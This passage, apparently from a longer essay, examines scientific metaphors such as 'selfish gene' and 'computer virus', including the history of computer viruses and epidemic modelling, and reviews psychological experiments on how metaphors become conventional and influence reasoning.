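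A standard example is how much food a young animal takes from its mother. An allele it got from her has a 1/2 chance of being in her next offspring too. If the young animal takes so much food that the next one starves, it may destroy another copy of that allele. An allele from the father has almost no chance of being in the next offspring if that one has a different father. Selection therefore favours paternal alleles that draw more from the mother than maternal alleles do. *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig* uses this case to illustrate how Haig, a biologist, treats an organism as a collective whose genes have competing interests. Asking what each gene would "want" is a quick way to reach the prediction, but the prediction is right only if the count of copies supports it.

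Biologists who study behaviour have long talked about agents and their goals, while population geneticists have mostly avoided such talk. The two traditions meet, and sometimes clash, in the study of genetic conflicts. In *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, Ågren and Patten (2022) recommend combining the creativity of thinking about agents with the population geneticists' approach. Many scientists already do something like this in private. *The two languages of science*, an essay from 2020, describes human terms for non-human things as particularly common in scientists' informal speech, though many scientists consider such terms improper in scientific writing.

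In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha says that a living thing must have what he calls unity of purpose to be treated as an agent, meaning that its traits must contribute to the same overall goal. An animal normally meets this condition, because its eyes, legs and stomach all help it survive and breed. An animal with the 90% allele meets it less well, because the allele can spread even if it reduces the animal's number of offspring by 30%. A biologist who treated that animal as a single agent trying to have as many offspring as possible could not explain why the allele was spreading, and would do better to consider the allele separately.

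An allele elsewhere in the genome that switched off the drive would save its carriers from losing offspring, so it would tend to spread too. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, found that the more a selfish genetic element affects the individual, the more likely other genes are to suppress it, and the faster the suppression spreads. Their results suggest that genetic conflict will often make little difference to the whole animal, so biologists who study behaviour can usually go on treating the animal as the agent.

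Biologists and philosophers still disagree about the theory itself. The University of Bergen announced a lecture in which Okasha would argue that many of Dawkins's insights are importantly correct after fifty years. Tanghe (2025), in *The Selfish Gene at 50*, thinks Dawkins presented the book's core message for the wrong reason, as a misguided argument against group selection. Noble and Noble (2025), in *How the Central Dogma and the Theory of Selfish Genes Misled…*, reject "selfish" both as a literal term and as a metaphor. They also object to the primacy the theory gives to genes, an objection that a different adjective wouldn't answer.

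### What readers conclude about people

The publisher encouraged readers to apply the book to themselves. In a blurb quoted in *Five objections to the selfish gene theory* (Korthof, 2026), it promised to introduce us to "ourselves as we really are". Ågren, who reviewed the new edition in *Science*, also sensed that "more than biology is at stake", and Oxford University Press now uses that line to advertise the edition.

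Some people have drawn conclusions about human nature from selfish genes, just as Midgley feared. The science writer Michael Shermer began an argument about human deception by claiming that a selfish gene model dictates "cunning and deceit". A blogger who had read Midgley's books found this disturbing and objected in Scientific American's *On selfish genes and human behaviour*. *Are Humans Selfish by Nature?*, from the book-summary company Shortform, answers "Yes, but we can change" and cites Dawkins.

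The ordinary sense of "selfish" makes this worse. Midgley pointed out in 2009, as quoted in RE:Online's *Saving Darwin from Dawkins*, that the word means not promoting other people's interests, rather than promoting your own. The helping allele spreads because the bird promotes its sister's interest, so someone who relies on the ordinary sense will expect the wrong behaviour.

These examples don't show how common the mistake is, or whether the word caused it. Dawkins thought in 1981 that his many lay readers had little trouble with the definition, and Midgley thought his typical reader already leaned towards egoism, but neither offered any data. People believed long before 1976 that everyone is out for themselves. The word may only reinforce that belief, as "selection" may reinforce the habit of seeing purpose in evolution.

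Experiments on what people infer from the phrase "selfish gene" are hard to find. Related research gives some reason to think that readers might resist inferring that people are naturally selfish. Dolan (2025), in *Why people think kindness is in your DNA but selfishness isn't*, reports a study in which people saw good behaviour as more deeply rooted in biology than bad behaviour, perhaps because good behaviour seemed more natural to them. Such people might believe more readily in genes for kindness than in genes for greed. To isolate the effect of the word, a researcher could describe the helpful bird to two groups, calling the allele "selfish" for one and "self-replicating" for the other, and then ask both whether people naturally care only about themselves.

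### "Selfish" under the three tests

Among biologists, "selfish" passes the definition test if they say which definition they are using. The helping allele is selfish by Dawkins's definition but is not a selfish genetic element, and biologists can reach both conclusions without thinking about selfish people. A general reader who has seen only the title has no definition to apply and would probably call the allele unselfish.

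For the replacement test, "X1" can replace "selfish" as the name for the property that Dawkins defined. Selection still favours helping a sister, because 1.5 is still more than 1, and the 90% allele still spreads if its carriers lose 30% of their offspring. In effect, Dawkins promised that his book would pass this test when he wrote that he could always "translate our sloppy language back into respectable terms". "We are born selfish" can't be translated, because we can't infer what people are like from genes being X1. Talk of what a gene "wants" also fails, as the intentional stance does with a chess computer, but biologists can drop that talk once they have counted the copies. A general reader who argues from selfish genes to selfish people has no such calculation to use in place of the metaphor.

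Biologists do least well on the inference test, because Dawkins himself drew a conclusion that only the ordinary sense of "selfish" supports. But one retracted sentence is weak evidence about a whole profession, and it concerned people, not the genes that biologists usually apply the word to. General readers make the same kind of error when they claim that the theory dictates cunning and deceit, since it can also predict that a bird will help its sister. Nobody has yet shown how many readers make this error, or how many would have avoided it if Dawkins had chosen another word.

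## Computer viruses: what the comparison with biology gets right and wrong

Taking "computer virus" literally misleads readers much less than taking "selfish gene" literally, which leads to wrong predictions about how birds treat their sisters. Readers who take "computer virus" literally will correctly expect the program to get in from outside, use its host to make copies, and pass to other machines through contact. They would be wrong to suppose that nobody made the virus, or that the machine will recover by itself.

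### A name from science fiction

Novelists used the word "virus" for a computer program before computer scientists did. In stories that David Gerrold turned into *When Harlie Was One* (1972), a program named VIRUS dials telephone numbers at random until it finds another computer, then copies itself there. Its inventor plans to sell a cure named VACCINE, but noise on a phone line makes VIRUS mutate and the cure stops working. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) knew of no earlier published use, though *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)* (Kopriva, 2024) dates this use to about 1970.

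The technical term "computer virus" comes from a security seminar at the University of Southern California. On 3 November 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student, thought of a program that would copy itself into other people's programs and spread as people ran those programs. His teacher Leonard Adleman suggested calling it a virus. According to Tech Wire Asia's *Here's how the computer virus was born 34 years ago*, Adleman was thinking of its "infectious" operation.

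Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, reports that the first virus took eight hours to write. He hid it in a new graphics program and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. He ran five trials with permission, and in each the virus gave him full control of the system in under an hour, once in under five minutes. The administrators responded by banning further security experiments.

### Cohen's definition and proof

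Cohen defined a computer virus as a program that can "infect" other programs, meaning that it can change them to include a copy of itself, possibly altered. "Infect" is also a biological word, but the rest of the definition explains what it means here.

The definition doesn't mention harm, so it includes programs that most people wouldn't call viruses. One of Cohen's examples is a virus that asks the user's permission, compresses a program to save disk space, and attaches itself so that it can unpack the program later. Another is a compiler that compiles a new version of itself. A compiler is software that turns a programmer's text into a program the machine can run.

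Cohen also proved that nobody can write a perfect virus detector. Suppose that somebody has written one, called D, which examines any program and always says correctly whether it is a virus. An attacker could then write this program:

```
CV:
   1. Ask D whether CV is a virus.
   2. If D answers "Yes", do nothing.
   3. If D answers "No", copy CV into another program.
```

If D answers "Yes", CV never copies itself, so it isn't a virus and D is wrong. If D answers "No", CV copies itself into another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong again. D therefore can't be perfect. Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will finish running. Nothing in Cohen's proof depends on biology.

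Antivirus software can still work, because it doesn't have to judge every possible program correctly. Cohen's sample virus put the line "1234567" at the start of each program it infected, so a scanner could find it by looking for that line, at least until somebody changed it to "123456". Commercial scanners looked for longer patterns, typically 16 to 30 bytes, and needed updating whenever new viruses appeared, according to Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues in *Fighting Computer Viruses*.

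### Worm or virus?

On 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Tappan Morris began to spread across the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. It broke into thousands of them, and some ended up running so many copies that they could do nothing else. The press called it a virus, but Spafford called it a worm, short for "tapeworm", the name John Brunner gave to self-spreading programs in his 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*.

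Spafford defines a worm as a program that runs on its own and sends complete copies of itself to other machines, and a virus as code that adds itself to another program and runs only when that program does. Morris's program was a worm because it ran on its own.

Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, tried instead to use biology to settle whether Morris's program was a virus or a worm. They asked which part of the system corresponded to the host. If programs were the hosts, "virus" was the wrong word, because Morris's program hadn't modified any. They decided the hosts were *processes*, or running programs. Morris's program had exploited one process to start another that would spread the infection, much as some viruses use a cell's machinery to make more viruses. Eichin and Rochlis also argued that the program could not be a worm because it had no connected segments.

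Spafford thought this showed the danger of borrowing terms from another discipline, since keeping up the analogy might require "an advanced degree in the biological sciences". He also rejected a proposal to call destructive programs viruses and harmless ones worms, because people disagreed about whether this program was destructive.

The two sides agreed about what the program did, so whether it was a virus or a worm depended only on how they defined the words, as in William James's story about the squirrel. The anatomy of real worms doesn't help classify software. Reynolds (1989) noted that some computer scientists were still arguing, but chose "worm", and that name has lasted. The paper's title, *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, refers to infestation with parasitic worms.

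The comparison with disease may have done more harm during the emergency. Many sites shut down their electronic mail when they learned that the program was using it to spread. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake, because the program had other ways in and people were also sending the instructions for stopping it by mail. Some critical messages arrived up to twenty hours late. Spafford describes sites that disconnected themselves as trying to "quarantine" their systems. A doctor can still treat a patient in quarantine, but these sites had cut themselves off from the instructions they needed. Still, an administrator who had never heard of quarantine might have done the same.

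### What carries over from biology

| | Biological virus | Computer virus | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | A living cell | A program, a document or the start-up sector of a disk | Yes |
| Copying | The cell's machinery makes new viruses | The computer runs the code, which writes new copies | Yes |
| Spread | Contact between hosts | Shared disks, files and networks | Yes |
| Dormancy | Some viruses stay inactive in the host's genes | The code can wait for a set date | Yes |
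| Origin | Evolution, with no author | Programmers, who wrote about six a day in the late 1990s | No |
| Recovery | The body often clears the infection | Somebody has to remove it, usually with software | No |

Cohen considered whether a computer virus could arise without an author, and compared the chance to that of monkeys at keyboards typing one.

Some less obvious conclusions about disease also apply to computer viruses. A disease that kills its victims quickly may not have time to spread. Kephart and colleagues describe something similar after 1992, when many people installed Windows 3.1. Viruses that infected program files tended to crash Windows, so users had to get rid of them, and some did so unknowingly by wiping the whole disk. Viruses in the start-up sector usually left Windows running, and they became more common while program-file viruses nearly disappeared.

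The body can kill an infected cell and grow another, but a computer user may have only one copy of an infected document, so antivirus programs try to repair it. They often succeed because a virus has to leave its host working to go unnoticed.

The comparison also gave researchers ideas. Cohen (1984) wrote in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that preventing infection might be impractical where people share widely, and that the biological analogy suggested looking for cures. At IBM, Kephart and colleagues later built a prototype of the defence that computers lacked. A PC sent any suspicious program to a central laboratory, where software got the virus to infect decoys, worked out how to recognise and remove it, and sent the cure back, typically in less than five minutes.

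Kephart and colleagues admitted that their way of finding patterns resembled an outmoded theory of the immune system, in which antibodies mould themselves to each invader. Stephanie Forrest's group followed the accepted theory more closely. Their software generated patterns at random and discarded any that matched the computer's existing programs, so a later match meant something had changed. Engineers can use either method, because a biological idea can work on computers even if it is wrong about the body.

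### Why most computers stayed healthy

Cohen had suggested that the mathematics of infectious disease might also describe computer viruses. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White tried this in 1991, as the survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) recounts. In the simplest model of this kind, any infected machine can infect any other, and a cured machine can catch the virus again.

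Let *i* be the proportion of machines infected. Suppose that each infected machine would pass the virus to 0.4 others per week if all the others were healthy, and that users clean infected machines at a rate of 0.1 per week. Then *i* changes at a weekly rate of

0.4*i*(1 − *i*) − 0.1*i*

The factor 1 − *i* is there because only healthy machines can catch the virus. When 75% of machines are infected, the first term (new infections) is 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.075, and the second (cures) is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The two balance, so the infected share stays at 75%, though the infected machines are not always the same ones.

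In general, the infected proportion settles at 1 minus the ratio of the cure rate to the infection rate. With an infection rate of 0.4, the virus would die out if users cleaned machines at a rate above 0.4. The point where the two rates are equal is the *epidemic threshold*.

The model didn't match how real computer viruses spread. Kephart and colleagues had kept records since 1990 on several hundred thousand PCs. Most known viruses never appeared on those machines, which the model could explain if the viruses were below the threshold. But a successful virus typically spread at a steady pace for about a year and then levelled off at a small fraction of the machines. With a cure rate of 0.1, the model gives a plateau of 1% only if the infection rate is about 0.101. It would be a strange coincidence for virus after virus to be that close to the threshold.

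The first attempt to repair the model dropped the assumption that every machine is in contact with every other. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the slow spread to people exchanging software mostly within small groups. In simulations this slowed the spread, but Kephart and colleagues found that it didn't lower the plateau enough.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), considered how unevenly the internet is connected. In a *scale-free network*, most machines have few connections but some have an enormous number. Let *λ* be the infection rate along a single connection, divided by the cure rate. In their model, the threshold for *λ* is

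(average number of connections) / (average of the squares of those numbers)

The formula squares the number of connections because a well-connected machine is both more likely to catch the virus and able to pass it to more machines. If 1,000 machines have six connections each, the threshold is 6/36, or about 0.17. If ten of them have 105 connections and the other 990 have five, the average is still six, but the average square rises from 36 to 135, and the threshold falls to about 0.04. In a scale-free network like the internet, the average square keeps growing as the network grows, so the threshold shrinks towards zero and a virus can persist however weakly it spreads.

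The model also explains why so few machines were infected. In the simulated network, machines had six connections on average, and the infected proportion was roughly 2*e*^(−1/(3*λ*)) for small *λ*, or about 7% when *λ* is 0.1 and 0.25% when it is 0.05. If every machine had exactly six connections, a virus with either value of *λ* would die out.

Later work limited this result. The threshold doesn't vanish completely in a finite network, and *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* finds that the ordinary behaviour returns if highly connected machines are rare enough. In eWeek's *Under the Microscope*, the researcher Lloyd objected that the 2001 model lets a cured machine catch the same virus again, whereas people become immune to most viruses after having them once. But a computer can catch a virus again if somebody removes it without fixing the weakness that let it in.

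The inference that the mathematics corrected came from ordinary epidemic models, which assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. That isn't true of people either, so the mistake can hardly be attributed to the word "virus". Kephart, quoted in eWeek, said that until recently there had been no quantitative theory of how the spread of disease depends on the detailed network of human contacts. Cohen had noticed in 1984 that a few users did most of the sharing on the systems he measured. He suggested that protecting them would slow a virus greatly, and that protecting a few "social" individuals might slow human diseases too.

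### What home users picture

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also examined records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Those that infected documents or start-up sectors had a typical lifetime of about 14 months, although antivirus software for a new virus was usually on sale within days or weeks. The researchers concluded that a virus's survival depends more on whether people take precautions than on whether a cure exists.

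Wash (2010), in *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, interviewed home users about the threats they imagined and the expert advice they followed. He found four ways of thinking about viruses. Some users knew only that viruses were bad. Others thought of them as very buggy software, as mischief, or as tools for crimes such as stealing personal information.

How people pictured viruses affected what they did. Those who thought of viruses as faulty software believed they could get one only by downloading and running it, so they were careful about what they downloaded and saw little need for antivirus software. Those who thought of viruses as tools for crime had more reason to scan regularly, since a program that steals information may go unnoticed.

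Wash was especially interested in *botnets*, networks of hijacked home computers that attackers use against other people. He argues that botnets exploit gaps in these pictures, so many users don't take the steps that would stop them. A user watching for lost files or stolen money may never notice a program that causes neither.

The comparison with disease could have helped here. People know that someone who feels well can still infect others, and that this is one reason to get vaccinated. Home users who took the word "virus" more seriously might have thought about the harm their computers could do to strangers.

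Vague beliefs may be a bigger problem than false ones. Wash and Rader (2015), in *Too Much Knowledge*, surveyed a large representative sample of American internet users. Many held only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and these people were the least likely to say they protected their computers.

### Alive and mostly accurate

"Computer virus" passes the definition test, because Cohen's definition includes the self-compiling compiler and excludes Morris's program, regardless of what biologists would say about either. Eichin and Rochlis show that specialists can still go back to the ordinary sense even when they have a definition. Outside the profession, people often call any malicious program a virus, even if it never copies itself.

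The word "virus" also passes the replacement test in the most important cases. If "V1" replaces it, D still gives the wrong answer about CV, and three quarters of the machines still stay infected. The suggestion that computers should have an immune system does depend on the word, because nobody would expect to need antibodies against a V1. But once IBM had a prototype immune system, its engineers could test whether it removed viruses without relying on the comparison with biology.

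There is little evidence that the word "virus" fails the inference test. The attempts at quarantine in 1988 may be an example of harm. The biological sense of the word also suggests that a virus has no author, but the people Wash interviewed who thought of mischief or crime assumed that someone had written it. The belief that a virus is faulty software is wrong, but it doesn't come from biology.

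The virus metaphor hasn't died the way "computer" did, because people still catch biological viruses, just as they still have memories. They also keep extending it, with "vaccines", "quarantine" and "disinfection". In the two-by-two table, it belongs with "I'm drowning in paperwork", among the metaphors that people notice and that cause few errors. Unlike the drowning metaphor, though, it is one people reason from, and their conclusions are usually right.

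A metaphor that is safe for this reason may stop being safe if the programs behave differently. A user who has learned that viruses spread by contact will know to be careful with a stranger's disk, but that caution won't help against a thief who has guessed a password.

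## What research on language shows about how metaphors age

Age alone evidently doesn't make a metaphor go dead. People have called certain programs viruses for more than forty years and still notice the comparison with disease, while "computer" stopped bringing to mind the human clerks it once referred to within a few decades. Philosophers have argued about what a metaphor contributes to a science before anyone can define the term, and psychologists have tested how people understand a metaphor as it becomes ordinary.

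### Words that come before their definitions

Some metaphors, such as the atom as a miniature solar system, only help to explain a theory that scientists can already state in other words. In *Metaphor and theory change* (1979), the philosopher Richard Boyd argued that others, which he called *theory-constitutive*, are part of the theory itself because scientists at first have no other way to express it. His main examples came from psychologists who described thinking as information processing and memory as a store that the mind searches. Nobody could list in advance the ways a mind resembles a computer. Boyd considered this a strength because it gave psychologists something to investigate.

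Boyd used the causal theory of reference to explain how a term nobody can define can still refer to something. The theory holds that people can name a thing they have contact with even if they describe it wrongly. People talked about water, for example, long before they knew any chemistry. On this view, the term "rotating electron" in 1925 could refer to a real property while giving a false picture of it.

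Contact isn't always enough for a scientific term to refer to something. The chemists who wrote about caloric had plenty of contact with hot objects, but caloric doesn't exist. Cummiskey (2010), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, builds on Boyd to deal with such failures. In Cummiskey's hybrid theory, reference depends on a description as well as on causes, and a metaphor can supply a rough description. If nothing fits that description, the term refers to nothing.

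In *Metaphor in science* (1979), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn replied to Boyd that he would have started from the same works, for nearly the same reasons. He thought that something like metaphor continues even after scientists have a proper model. Niels Bohr replaced the picture of the atom as a miniature solar system with charged particles that obeyed stated laws, but physicists still had to find out which laws of mechanics applied to electrons and how far electrons resembled little balls. Boyd believed that scientists gradually fit their words to divisions that exist in nature, but Kuhn doubted that anyone could say what those divisions are without using the words of some theory.

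Zenon Pylyshyn, who wanted his colleagues to treat computation as a literal account of thinking, was suspicious of metaphors. He worried that they can make people feel they have explained something when they haven't. For example, a psychologist who says that we inspect mental pictures with the mind's eye still has to explain how that eye sees. Pylyshyn thought the difference between a literal term and a metaphorical one lay mostly in how specialists use it. A literal term has a stable, generally accepted meaning, and its users believe they are describing the world as it is. If he was right, readers can't tell from a sentence alone whether its metaphor is dead.

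Boyd and Pylyshyn disagree less than they seem to. The metaphors Boyd describes succeed only if researchers find out which similarities hold, and Pylyshyn complained about researchers who stop before doing so.

### Do people still think with old metaphors?

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson made the stronger claim that everyone, not only scientists, understands abstract subjects largely through metaphor. English speakers say that a couple is at a crossroads, that a marriage is on the rocks, or that two people have come a long way. These phrases are so common that hardly anyone notices them, yet they all fit one metaphor, in which love is a journey and the lovers are travellers. Lakoff and Johnson concluded that this metaphor is part of how people think about love as well as how they talk about it.

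Beger and Smith (2020) apply this to electricity in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their book on metaphors in science. When people talk about electricity as a fluid, the fluid's flow corresponds to the current, and obstacles in its way correspond to whatever impedes the current. The correspondence is only partial, so a student who also carries over the fluid's thickness will get a wrong idea of electrical impedance.

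Critics objected that Lakoff and Johnson had inferred what people think from what people say, often using examples that the two had picked or made up. A word can outlast the comparison that produced it. "Muscle", for example, comes from the Latin for "little mouse", a comparison English speakers no longer make when they use the word. To find out whether people still make a comparison, psychologists had to measure something other than the words.

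### The career of metaphor

*The Career of Metaphor* (2005), by the psychologists Bowdle and Gentner, proposed that people understand new and old metaphors differently. Someone who reads "An obsession is a tumour" for the first time has to compare the two things, and may notice that both grow inside a person and do harm. If the same reader then meets "Doubt is a tumour" and "A grudge is a tumour", the comparison gives the same result each time, and "tumour" gradually acquires a second meaning, roughly "anything that grows inside you and harms you". The reader can then put something new straight into that category without thinking about medicine.

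"Roadblock" and "gold mine" both acquired second meanings of this kind. A word doesn't acquire one if the comparison suggests no useful category. Comparing the sun to a tangerine, for example, suggests only the category of round orange things, which nobody needs a word for. A word can also fail to acquire a second meaning because another word already has it, which is why "silver mine" doesn't mean a source of something valuable. "Electronic brain" may have lost out to "computer" in the same way.

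Bowdle and Gentner describe two ways a metaphor can die. In the first, both meanings survive but people no longer connect them, as with a culture of bacteria and a culture of learning. In the second, people forget the older meaning, as happened with "computer". Few people who call a film a blockbuster know that the word once meant a bomb that could destroy a city block. "Memory" hasn't quite died in either way, because people can still see the connection when someone points it out.

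The theory also explains how a metaphor can go dead and keep misleading people. People making a comparison carry over only the properties that fit the likeness they have found, but when they put something into a category, they assume it has all the category's properties. Bowdle and Gentner give "A gene is a blueprint" as an example of a conventional metaphor, in which "blueprint" means anything that provides a plan. If people think of a plan as having a separate line for each part of the finished object, they may assume each part of the body has its own gene. Dawkins used the example of a recipe to correct this mistake. People who no longer notice the comparison with a drawing have no reason to check where the likeness ends.

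### Ageing a metaphor in the laboratory

Bowdle and Gentner used grammar to test their theory. "Tape is like glue" compares two things, while "Pepper is a spice" puts one thing into a category. If metaphors turn from comparisons into categories as they age, people should prefer "is like" for new metaphors and accept "is" more readily for older ones.

In the first experiment, 16 students saw each statement in both forms and marked which sounded more natural. A score of 10 meant a strong preference for "is", and 1 meant a strong preference for "is like":

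| Kind of statement | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal comparison | Tape is (like) glue | 2.72 |
| New metaphor | A mind is (like) a kitchen | 2.81 |
| Conventional metaphor | An opportunity is (like) a doorway | 4.35 |
| Literal category | Pepper is (like) a spice | 8.99 |

The students treated new metaphors almost exactly like literal comparisons. Conventional metaphors had moved towards categories but were still a long way from them.

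In the second experiment, 32 students pressed a key as soon as they understood a statement. They took 2.87 seconds on average for new metaphors with "like" and 3.25 seconds without it. For conventional metaphors the order was reversed, at 2.26 seconds with "like" and 2.06 without. Bowdle and Gentner had expected students who explained a conventional metaphor to mention both things being compared ("both obsessions and tumours grow inside you") more often if it contained "like", but there was no reliable difference.

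These two experiments compared old metaphors with new ones, so the two groups may have differed in ways other than age. In the third, Bowdle and Gentner tried to age new metaphors themselves. They gave 48 students sets of similes such as "An acrobat is like a butterfly" and "A figure skater is like a butterfly", and asked them to write another with a similar meaning by completing "____ is like a butterfly". After a 20-minute break, the students chose between "A ballerina is a butterfly" and "A ballerina is like a butterfly".

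Students who had practised on the similes gave "is" an average score of 3.87, compared with 3.52 for words they had not practised. Reading "like a butterfly" several times could in itself have pushed students towards "like" or away from it, so some sets contained literal comparisons instead, such as "A bee is like a butterfly". These sets produced a score of 3.62, which was not reliably different from the score without practice. So the change seems to come from using the word as a metaphor, not just from seeing it.

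The effect was small. Conventional metaphors scored about 6.1 in the same session, so three similes moved a new metaphor's score about 13% of the way to that level. The students' preferences don't show whether they drew any false conclusions about ballerinas.

Another of the theory's predictions bears on Lakoff and Johnson. If people understand an old metaphor as a category, it should no longer bring the rest of the comparison to mind. Bowdle and Gentner cite a 1992 experiment in which people read passages that described, for example, a debate as a race, and that ended with another metaphor. People read the final metaphor faster when it continued the comparison if it was new, but this made no difference if it was conventional.

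People can sometimes still draw on the comparison behind a conventional metaphor. Thibodeau and Durgin tested whether reading conventional metaphors helps people understand new ones based on the same comparison. Their first experiment found no benefit. A second, with better materials, found one, and a third showed that it was specific to the shared comparison. Lakoff and Johnson therefore seem to be right that people think with the comparisons behind some old metaphors in some settings, but the use of a familiar phrase is not enough to show that they are doing so.

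### Is it age or quality?

Glucksberg and Haught (2006), in *Can Florida Become Like the Next Florida?*, objected that readers understand some new metaphors as categories from the start. They added an adjective to each of Bowdle and Gentner's new metaphors, so that "A newspaper is a telescope" became "A newspaper is a daily telescope". There are no daily telescopes, so "A newspaper is *like* a daily telescope" compares a newspaper to something that doesn't exist. Sixteen students understood the original metaphors about half a second faster with "like", as before. They understood the versions with an adjective faster without "like", in 4.54 seconds rather than 5.17.

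Many scientific terms, like "daily telescope", join a metaphorical noun to a modifier that doesn't fit the noun's literal meaning. Viruses in nature don't infect computers, and the selection that breeders practise isn't natural. Glucksberg and Haught didn't test scientific terms, but their result suggests that people could treat "computer virus" as the name of a new category the first time they hear it.

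Jones and Estes (2006) compared the effects of how conventional a metaphor has become with those of its *aptness*, or how well it captures important features of its subject. Aptness predicted whether people preferred "is" to "is like", how quickly they understood a metaphor, and whether they counted its subject as a member of the category. Conventionality didn't reliably predict any of these. Bowdle and Gentner had found the opposite among their new metaphors, where students preferred "like" more strongly for the apter ones. The two properties are hard to separate. According to *Metaphor Aptness And Conventionality*, people tend to rate a metaphor similarly on both, perhaps because apt metaphors become common and familiar ones feel apt.

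Ichien and Holyoak (2026) call the relation between metaphor and analogy unsettled. In *Beyond Analogy*, they compared the two directly by turning analogies such as "old age is to life as evening is to day" into metaphors such as "Old age is the evening of life". A good metaphor needed a valid analogy behind it, but a valid analogy wasn't enough to make a metaphor good. For example, "Day is the life of evening" rests on the same analogy but conveys almost nothing.

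The dispute matters less for scientific terms than it might seem to. The new category can contain a false property whether the word came to name that category through repetition or because it was apt from the start.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on whether a metaphor changes people's conclusions are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real virus or wild beast. The respondents wanted to find the source of the virus and stop it from spreading, and to catch the beast and then kill or cage it.

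In one experiment, 485 students read a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. One version described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, but both gave the same statistics. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of students who read the beast version proposed enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of those who read the virus version. The rest proposed reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% said the metaphor had influenced them most, while nearly everyone else pointed to the statistics.

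In later experiments, changing a single word was enough to shift opinion: 71% favoured enforcement after reading "beast" and 54% after "virus". When people instead gave a synonym for one of these words before reading a report without the metaphor, the difference disappeared (64% and 65%), so having beasts or viruses in mind wasn't enough. The metaphor also affected which information people wanted to look up next, but only when the metaphor came at the beginning of the report.

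In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) pointed out that the short report contained other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". They also argued that the "beast" and "virus" metaphors needed to be compared with a neutral description of crime. They added a version that called crime a "problem" and wrote others without the extra metaphors. In four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, they found no effect of the metaphor. The largest had 1,026 participants, enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement), the averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the report used.

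Steen and colleagues asked people to rank five set policies, three of which counted as enforcement, whereas the students in the first study, in 2011, had answered in their own words. The five policies came from a later study, Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), which did find an effect, even among people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read.

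Most of the evidence since then favours an effect. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) found that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies but the metaphors still influenced people. A reanalysis of the data from the four unsuccessful experiments also found an influence. FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful German replication by Christmann and Göhring (2016). Together, the studies suggest that the effect is real but smaller than the first results implied, and depends on how researchers ask the question.

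If so, a metaphor can affect people's judgment without their noticing, as Lakoff feared. But these experiments don't show that a metaphor leads people to false conclusions, because neither answer about Addison was false. A city with rising crime may need more police, better schools or both. Wrong answers are easier to identify in science. For example, Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite earlier work in which people reasoned differently about electricity depending on whether they thought of it as flowing water or as a crowd. A crowd gets through two gates faster than through one, which correctly suggests that adding a second resistor in parallel lets more current through. Someone who thinks of a resistor only as an obstacle might expect the second one to reduce the current.

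### Beginners start the career again

Taber's phantom metaphors are dead for experts but live again for each new student. *Death of metaphors in life science?* (Rundgren, Hirsch and Tibell, 2009), a study of upper secondary and university students, attributes this to a lack of practice. A student who has just met the term "covalent bond" can rely only on the everyday meaning of "bond", while a chemist has years of experience in reasoning about molecules.

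Rundgren and colleagues add that a metaphor can be good for one purpose and bad for another. Scientists want one that makes an abstract idea easier to work with without distorting it, while students need one that connects with something they already know.

Studies of children suggest that phrasing a metaphor as a simile can help. Bowdle and Gentner cite research in which preschool children failed to understand "Plant stems are drinking straws" but understood "Plant stems are like drinking straws". The word "like" signals a comparison. A teacher can give students both the comparison and its limits by saying that an electron is *like* a spinning top in that it has angular momentum, but unlike one in that it has no surface.

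But experts don't necessarily stop using metaphors. Another study that Bowdle and Gentner cite found that psychology students used more metaphors for the mind as they gained expertise. Their expertise may lie in knowing where each metaphor stops working.

Statisticians have a similar problem with words they took from everyday English. The statistics educator Jennifer Kaplan and her colleagues asked students what they understood by words such as "random", "spread" and "confidence". In everyday speech, "random" can mean haphazard, unexpected or odd, and many students gave it meanings like these. In statistics, a simple random sample of 50 students is one chosen so that every possible group of 50 is equally likely. Someone who questions the first 50 students to leave the library has chosen them haphazardly, but has no chance of reaching students who never go there.

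The everyday meaning of "random" also suggests that random results have no pattern. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, there is about a 77% chance of a run of at least four heads or four tails. Somebody who expects random results to look disorderly may wrongly suspect the coin. But people could make this mistake without ever hearing the word "random".

### Five conditions for a harmless death

None of these experiments followed a scientific term through its whole career. The five conditions below are a synthesis of the experiments and the cases in the earlier sections. A borrowed word is more likely to go dead without misleading people if:

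1. **An agreed definition decides the hard cases.** Without one, people have to go back to the ordinary sense, as they did when they argued about whether ENIAC was a brain. Boyd's theory-constitutive metaphors begin without a definition and need one later.
2. **Nobody would take the ordinary sense literally.** Nobody thinks that a computer with a virus has a sore throat, but many of Darwin's readers already believed in somebody who could do the selecting. Glucksberg and Haught's daily telescopes point the same way, since people turned more readily to the new meaning when the literal one was impossible.
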